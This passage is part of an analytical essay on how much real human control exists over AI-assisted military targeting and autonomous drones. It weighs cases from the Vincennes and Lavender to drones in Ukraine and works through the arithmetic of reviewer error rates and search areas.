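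Participants in these experiments faced no penalty for rejecting the machine's advice. Rejecting it is harder for an officer whose superior wants more targets, and the evidence on obedience to human orders suggests that many people would give in.

### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion. They say that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output.

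The ship's recordings showed that Aegis had measured a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, though it did not explicitly identify the aircraft as an airliner. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that a fighter was descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and he had only a few minutes to decide. One officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial.

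Aegis had supplied information that could have prevented the attack, so the main failure was in the crew's competence under stress, and the lack of time made it worse. The captain was free to hold fire, but his information about the aircraft came from crew members who had misread or misreported their screens. Aegis did not choose the target or fire on its own, and it was not AI of the kind that armies now use to find targets.

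On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and had received no valid reply from the Tornado's identification equipment, which answers a coded radio signal from friendly forces. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile.

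British investigators found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their battery lacked some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to compare their radar picture with other units'. They had trained to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, and say an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed. Automation bias alone does not explain the accidents, because a crew with no other source of information has little basis for overruling the machine.

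### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation into Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza. The investigation, which drew on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew from checking a sample that about one in ten had been marked by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Officers also described pressure to supply more targets.

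The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues believe the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting in *The Washington Post*, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. That would shift the blame to the commanders, but the problem would remain. A commander who decides that a 90 percent chance of being right is enough has accepted in advance that one target in ten may be the wrong person, and the officer who later approves a name is only applying his rule. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an army can set a low standard and then review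 the names too quickly.

If the officers' account is accurate, reviewers lacked both enough time and independent information, and the pressure for targets may have limited their freedom to refuse. Israel's use of software to help generate targets in Gaza is well established, but the error rate, the usual length of a review and the number of people who died because of Lavender's mistakes remain unverified.

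### The 2026 war against Iran

American forces used AI to select targets much faster in their war against Iran. Their main tool was reportedly the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and recognises objects in images. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. NDTV reports that Anthropic's AI tools were also used for operations in Iran.

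The reviews were not necessarily careless just because they were fast. Before the war, an Army corps with 20 people using Maven had performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the 20 people process as many targets, they have about a hundredth of the working hours for each one. That is harmless if the software has only taken over copying coordinates between databases, but dangerous if it also does the checking.

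One strike during the war hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. NDTV does not report that AI played a part in the strike. Maven was widely used elsewhere in the war, but that does not show that it proposed the school as a target.

Without the findings, nobody can say which condition for a real decision failed at Minab, or whether the approval was the problem. An old database might have listed the school as part of the base, an analyst might have misread an image, or a weapon aimed at the base might have missed. If software proposed the building as a target, investigators would need to find out whether the officer who approved it had a recent image and enough time to examine it.

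### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches a third of the mistakes without rejecting any correct targets. She stops 33 wrong strikes and lets 67 through. About 7 percent of the 967 targets she approves are wrong, compared with 10 percent before her review. She has saved lives, but someone who heard only that a human had approved every strike would probably expect far fewer mistakes.

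Suppose she spends three minutes on each target, and every further minute gives her the same chance of noticing a mistake she has missed so far. The table shows what would happen if her commander changed the time per target.

| Time per target | Mistakes she catches | Wrong targets approved | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80 | 20 | 200 hours |
| 3 minutes | 33 | 67 | 50 hours |
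| 1 minute | 13 | 87 | 17 hours |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 96 | less than 6 hours |

At 20 seconds the review has almost no effect, though the records would still show a human approval for every strike. Real reviewers won't follow this formula exactly. Short reviews may catch more mistakes than the table shows, because reviewers may spot the most obvious ones at once. Longer reviews may catch fewer than it shows, because extra time helps only if the file contains some sign of the mistake. If 40 of the 100 mistakes leave no trace in the material on her screen, she will approve at least 40 wrong targets however long she looks.

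Better software can lead to more wrong targets being approved if the reviewer relaxes and commanders attack more targets. Suppose the software makes only 20 mistakes per 1,000 targets, but the reviewer catches just a tenth of them. She approves 18 wrong targets, far fewer than 67. But if commanders use the software to attack five times as many targets, it makes 100 mistakes again and she approves 90 of them.

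### Which remedies work

Some evidence supports *training*. In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid. People trained about automation bias were less likely to follow the aid's wrong advice (errors of commission), but just as likely as untrained people to miss problems the aid had not flagged. The West Point results also suggest, but don't prove, that military education helps. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to be careful with very short courses, which might leave officers more confident in AI but no better at catching its mistakes.

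An army can also measure whether its training works. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. Commanders could likewise plant wrong targets among the real nominations, with a safeguard so that nobody attacks them. The share that reviewers catch would be much more informative than their approval rate.

Showing uncertainty seems to influence people who have learned to pay attention to it. West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The comparable public sample responded almost the same way to both descriptions. But the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, so the descriptions the cadets responded to had no bearing on its accuracy. A confidence figure on a target could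 mislead officers in the same way unless someone has checked it against real results. The figure should also be specific to the target, since software that is reliable on average may be very unreliable about an unusual building.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, and cite an experiment in which measures of this kind reduced overreliance in planning healthy meals. The idea is sensible, but the volunteers in their own study committed to an answer before the robot spoke and still abandoned it most of the time. Forming an opinion first probably helps only if the person has good grounds for it.

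*A second reviewer* helps more when his judgment is independent of the first reviewer's. If he independently catches a third of the 67 mistakes that the first reviewer missed, 44 remain. If both look at the same summary and make the same mistakes, all 67 remain. Skitka and colleagues also tested pairs, and found them as likely as people working alone to follow wrong directions from an automated aid and to miss problems it had not flagged. An army that wants a second reviewer should therefore give him different information, such as a new video, and not tell him what his colleague decided. Software could do part of this job. According to NDTV, some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. For example, a map might show a school where the military database shows a barracks.

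The evidence for a *slower tempo* is mixed. Salatino and colleagues summarise an experiment in which people screened luggage in 4.5 or 9 seconds. The shorter limit hurt their performance, but it did so with or without an automated aid. In another experiment, people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with automated advice, and they noticed fewer of its errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. *Split-Second Decisions* found no such effect, perhaps because its wrong suggestions were easy to recognise quickly. These experiments varied the time limit only by seconds, so they don't show whether an extra ten minutes would help an army.

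Extra time is most likely to help if the reviewer can use it to get new information, for instance by asking a drone crew to fly past the house again. But a mobile missile launcher may move or fire while the reviewer waits. An army can check most fixed targets, such as buildings, against recent pictures before a war begins and again before it attacks.

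## Whether a weapon stays controlled after launch

A careful approval can be out of date before the weapon arrives. An officer may approve a strike on a barracks, and five minutes later a school bus may stop at the gate. Saving the passengers then depends on whether the crew can still contact the weapon and on the permissions they gave it before launch.

### Intervening and limiting

People can control a weapon in use by intervening in the attack or by limiting the weapon beforehand.

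An operator watching an attack can *intervene* by aborting a strike in its last seconds, recalling a drone that is still searching, or vetoing one target and letting the drone look for another. She needs a working radio link, a view of the target and enough time to act.

A commander *limits* a weapon by deciding before launch what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. A drone that attacks only radars will not attack a bus, and one that searches for ten minutes at noon will be gone before the evening traffic starts. A cap on the number of strikes contains the damage if the other limits fail. A single-use drone can strike only once, but launching a hundred of them allows up to a hundred strikes.

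Without a link, the weapon has to enforce these limits itself. A time limit is relatively easy to enforce, because jamming doesn't stop a clock and a flat battery ends any search. An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position. Ukrainian drones that cannot rely on satellite navigation compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). If the resulting position is off by two kilometres, the boundary the drone enforces will be off by the same distance. If ten drones share a limit of three strikes, they also have to exchange data on what they have hit, and jamming can prevent that.

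### Jamming, speed and numbers

Both armies in Ukraine flood drone frequencies with radio noise. Ukrainian pilots have reportedly lost thousands of drones a month to this jamming, according to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

Designers have to decide what a drone does when it loses its operator's signal. It could land, fly home or blow itself up over an empty field, so that it never attacks without someone watching. But the enemy could then stop every attack with a jammer. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, the drone maker KrattWorks claims that when jamming cuts off satellite navigation, its drone can autonomously either turn back or fly on until the satellite signal returns.

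Armies have a strong reason to prefer drones that can continue on their own. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The estimate may overstate the gain, because the interviewees included manufacturers and some strikes only had to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target. But even half the claimed gain would be hard for an outnumbered army to give up.

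Russia's V2U attack drone has no control link for an enemy to jam. Analysts who examined crashed examples concluded that it can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h and strike without human intervention (Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*). If they are right, its Russian operators cannot recall it after launch either.

A weapon can move too fast for an operator to intervene, even when the link works. At 100 km/h, a drone covers its last 400 metres in about 14 seconds and its last 100 in less than four. An operator who sees a child in those last seconds has to recognise what she is seeing, decide to intervene and press the button before the drone arrives.

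Weapons are harder to control after launch when there are many of them. Russia often launches dozens or hundreds of attack drones at once, more than Ukrainian pilots can intercept by hand. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes an interceptor that steers itself in the last part of its flight, so that one operator can manage several. But an operator who checks ten weapons in turn, for five seconds each, leaves each one unwatched for 45 of every 50 seconds.

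All this moves the human decision to an earlier stage. The Washington Times (2025) quotes a general who thinks judgment must remain human but may have to "move upstream, to design, testing and policy".

### Drones that finish an attack alone

In 2025 a Ukrainian crew attacked warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved in. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes the third attempt, which used a Bumblebee drone. The pilot and his navigator compared the camera image with a map, agreed on a building and flipped a switch. The drone lost contact during its dive but kept going and exploded against the building's wall while another drone filmed it. The crew had chosen the building, but they could not have turned the drone away if a family had walked out during the dive.

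Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a similar sequence shown on the drone's screen. The signal drops several times, a message says the drone is waiting for confirmation of its target, and then the drone locks on and attacks without further input. These two cases are good evidence that drones can complete attacks on targets people have chosen.

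The evidence on how often and how well they do this is weaker. The Bumblebee's maker claimed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but the figure comes from its own brochure and doesn't show how many drones hit anything. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module for other firms' drones, had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, though crews may not have used them all. Technicians told The New York Times that such weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. The CSIS figures can still be right, since a good pilot may be more accurate than the software with a clear signal but can't hit anything without one.

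Ukraine's security service attacked Russian airbases with drones in June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb. By its own account, reported by International Business Times Australia, the drones were designed to use AI to follow a planned route if they lost their signal, and to set off their warheads when they reached and identified the target. The account describes only the design, so it doesn't show how many drones actually attacked that way. Bombers parked on an airfield are also an unusually easy target to set limits for before launch, because a commander can study the site for weeks and few civilians go there.

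Ukraine's fixed-wing "middle strike" drones fly up to 200 kilometres behind the front. They gained AI guidance in 2026, according to Trench Art. The defence ministry, as reported by Euromaidan Press, says an operator flies the drone to a designated grid square on the map, where onboard computers take over navigation and targeting. Taken literally, this means software picks the target, which would make the drone a lethal autonomous weapon system under the Geneva definition. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, says instead that the drones home in "semi-autonomously". It reports that analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. The analysts could establish that a drone had hit a truck, but not who or what had chosen it. A researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *Ukraine* says the precise role of AI in one such drone, the Hornet, remains unclear.

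### Kargu-2 and other weapons that search

Israel's Harpy can search for up to nine hours, but it looks for radars, which are hard to confuse with civilians. The drone researcher Zak Kallenborn points out that a child walking down the street won't be carrying a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. The most disputed reports concern weapons that search with cameras.

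The best-known case is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that pro-government forces had attacked retreating troops in 2020 with drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter that a person can fly or that can steer itself by machine vision. The panel wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová published by the Red Cross, reproduces the passage together with a sceptical article from The Verge.

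The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone without an operator (Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, 2021). Kallenborn thought the report heavily implied that the weapons had used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that people could use the Kargu-2 autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether they had. Howitzers and long-range rockets had also fired in the fighting, which made it hard to attribute any death to a drone. Ismail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, denied that the weapon attacks by itself and said a person clearly issues the final order in the Turkish system (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). He had an interest in saying so, and Turkish procedure doesn't settle what Libyan forces did. The report is therefore decent evidence that such weapons were in Libya and weak evidence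 that one of them attacked a person autonomously. Wreckage may not help, because an autonomous Kargu-2 looks exactly like a manual one, as Kallenborn observes.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, has described a clearer case. He told New Scientist in June 2026 that a Ukrainian unit had tested ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar two years earlier. They flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", with no connection and no video. In this mode, "everything it sees will be killed", as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him. People piloting other drones later found that the targets had included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". But he had not supervised the test and nobody recorded the attacks, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο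 μέτωπο*, so the unit inferred the cause of death. Kyiv has not confirmed the story.

If this is true, the unit limited the area, the time and the number of strikes, but not the type of target. It was relying on there being no civilians in that stretch of the front. A medic or a surrendering soldier would have had no protection.

The evidence is better for the Russian attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Wreckage from the Zaporizhzhia attacks contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator. The software was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts who read it said it showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. However, the investigators belong to one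 side in the war, and the newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two drones other than the one that killed the three people.

Faulty recognition may have had little to do with the deaths. The drone apparently failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached the propane tanks it was looking for (The Insider). Nobody could recall it after launch. The area and type of target were both narrowly limited, but the limits protected nobody because the people who set them had chosen a place where civilians buy fuel.

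The Zaporizhzhia case also updates earlier accounts of drone autonomy in the war. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) described drones in the war as having machine learning with "some limited AI adaptations", and that December The New York Times knew of none that automated every step of a mission. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. By August Ukraine was testing its own in Crimea, though most drones in the war still have pilots.

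### Predicting what the weapon will do

To predict how a weapon will behave within its limits, a commander usually has to rely on tests.

Tests show less about a weapon's error rate than people tend to assume. Suppose engineers show a drone 300 civilian vehicles and it mistakes none of them for an army truck. A drone that misidentifies 1 percent of civilian vehicles would still pass that test about one time in twenty. The engineers would need about 3,000 vehicles without a mistake to rule out an error rate of 0.1 percent with the same confidence.

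That calculation also depends on the vehicles in the war looking like the ones in the test. When NORDA let a reporter watch a drone chase a car through farmland, the drone caught up every time, but it was daylight, the car was slow and alone, and there were no branches or power lines in the way. CSIS found that bad weather can disable sensors and that software has trouble tracking fast or camouflaged targets. Russian crews have also painted vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse image recognition, though nobody has shown publicly that the paint works. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that its software can tell decoys from real equipment by their shape, surface and heat, but it has not published an error rate.

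CSIS reports that recognition software needs constant new data to stay accurate, so without updates a drone becomes less accurate as the enemy adapts. But each update can also change the weapon that engineers tested. NORDA's module could guide a drone for 400 metres in its early versions and 2,000 metres in the fifth. At 100 km/h, this raised the time a drone might spend out of contact from 14 seconds to 72. An officer who had approved the early version for use near a road would have had good reason to reconsider. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that military institutions are built to write rules for hardware that stays the same for years, and cope badly with a weapon whose abilities may grow within a week.

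Weapons may also interact with each other. The same article warns of a "flash crash" on the battlefield, a reference to the day in May 2010 when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. Two hostile groups of drones might each be programmed to attack only if the other attacks first. If one drone mistook a flare for a launch and fired, the other side would return fire as programmed, and dozens of drones could be fighting before either commander had heard of it. This could happen even if each group had passed every test alone, because an army can test its own drones together but not against the enemy's software. Nobody appears to have documented such a chain reaction in combat, so this remains a forecast.

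### Fifty square kilometres and two wrong matches

A commander wants to send drones to find army trucks in an area of 50 square kilometres with 200 civilian vehicles on the roads. In tests, the software mistook 1 percent of civilian vehicles for army trucks, so she should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 wrong matches. If she confines the search to 5 square kilometres with 20 civilian vehicles, she should expect 0.2.

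The sum assumes that the drones examine every vehicle exactly once and that the 1 percent rate still holds outside the test. If the mistakes are also independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n vehicles.

| Search | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km² | 200 | 2 | 87% |
| 5 km² | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5 km² with a busy market | 200 | 2 | 87% |
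| 50 km² for three hours, 100 new vehicles an hour | 500 | 5 | 99% |

The market shows why a small area is not enough by itself. The risk depends on how many civilian vehicles the drones examine, and a longer search raises that number as new traffic arrives. The errors may also not be independent. If the software mistakes one model of delivery van for a target, the drones could destroy ten in an afternoon at a depot full of them, even if a district without those vans is safe.

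A smaller search area may contain fewer army trucks, which tempts commanders to keep it large. Ukrainian drone crews have a further incentive, because they earn points towards new equipment for verified kills, The Washington Times reports. If army trucks are spread as evenly as civilian ones, searching a tenth of the area finds a tenth as many of both, and the share of strikes that hit civilians stays the same. A commander can lower that share only by choosing an area where army trucks make up more of the traffic. If her intelligence is old and the convoy has left, every match will be wrong.

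The sum leaves out most of what matters legally. A bus with forty passengers counts the same as an empty car, and people standing beside a real army truck or soldiers trying to surrender don't count at all. A wrong match may not lead to a strike, for instance if the drones have already used their warheads, and a strike on a correctly matched target can still kill the wrong people. The sum would not include the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone seems to have missed its target rather than mistaken something else for it.

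### The comparison with artillery

Supporters of autonomous weapons can argue that limits set in advance are enough control, because armies already accept them for artillery. Nobody can recall a shell, so the commander controls it by choosing the place, the time and the number of rounds. By this argument, a drone restricted to one valley, ten minutes and one type of target, such as army trucks, is under the same kind of control. It may be safer than a shell, which explodes wherever it lands, because it can hold its fire if it finds no truck.

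Some arithmetic supports this. If a shell endangers everything within 50 metres, 50 shells that do not overlap cover about 0.4 square kilometres. At the example's density of four civilian vehicles per square kilometre, that area would contain between one and two on average. The drones searching 5 square kilometres would wrongly match an average of only 0.2 civilian vehicles.

The reply is that an artillery commander knows what she is shooting at, while the user of an autonomous weapon does not. A gunner can have a drone look over 0.4 square kilometres just before firing and hold fire if there is a bus there. Nobody can check 50 square kilometres of moving traffic that way. Shells also scatter around a chosen point in a pattern that gunners have measured, whereas a recognition error can send an autonomous weapon at anything that resembles an army truck, perhaps miles from where the commander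 expected it to strike. Shells also land so soon after firing that little can change at the target.

The reply is strong when a weapon searches a wide area for a long time, but weak when the search is short. If a drone has two minutes to find a tank in a field that its crew can see, the crew know about as much as gunners do. The reply also overstates how much gunners know, because they sometimes fire at map squares that nobody has looked at for hours. The ICRC accepts part of the argument. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces, it described autonomous weapons as mostly attacking certain military objects, for limited periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision, and it based its treaty proposals partly on that practice. Jamming removes the close supervision. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct machines by intent and constraints, but they also list monitoring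 the situation among the functions of mission command, and a commander whose drone has no link has only the constraints to rely on.

Better evidence could settle much of this. Makers and armies publish hit rates, but these don't show how often a drone mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. A drone that hits 80 percent of its targets could mistake one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a target, or one in ten. Independent testers would have to measure this error rate on ordinary traffic, in bad weather and under jamming, and again after each update. Armies would also have to record how often drones strike outside their assigned area.

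The most direct test would compare forecasts with results. Before each search, the commander would write down how many wrong strikes she expects, and gunners would do the same for their fire missions. If a hundred searches with a forecast of 0.2 each produced about 20 wrong strikes, and the gunners' forecasts were no more accurate, limits set in advance would deserve as much trust as artillery gets. If the searches produced 60, the commanders would not have understood the weapons well enough to predict what they would do after launch.

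Such records are hard to get from a weapon that sends no video and destroys itself. Small Wars Journal warns that attacks without a data link may leave no operator logs, which makes violations easier to deny. Piloted drones could film the area afterwards, as they did near Chasiv Yar, but by then the footage may show only a burnt truck. Outsiders learned as much as they did about the Zaporizhzhia drones because several failed to explode and the software in the one that struck was not encrypted. Ukraine encrypts its own drone software so that the Russians cannot copy it, according to CSIS.
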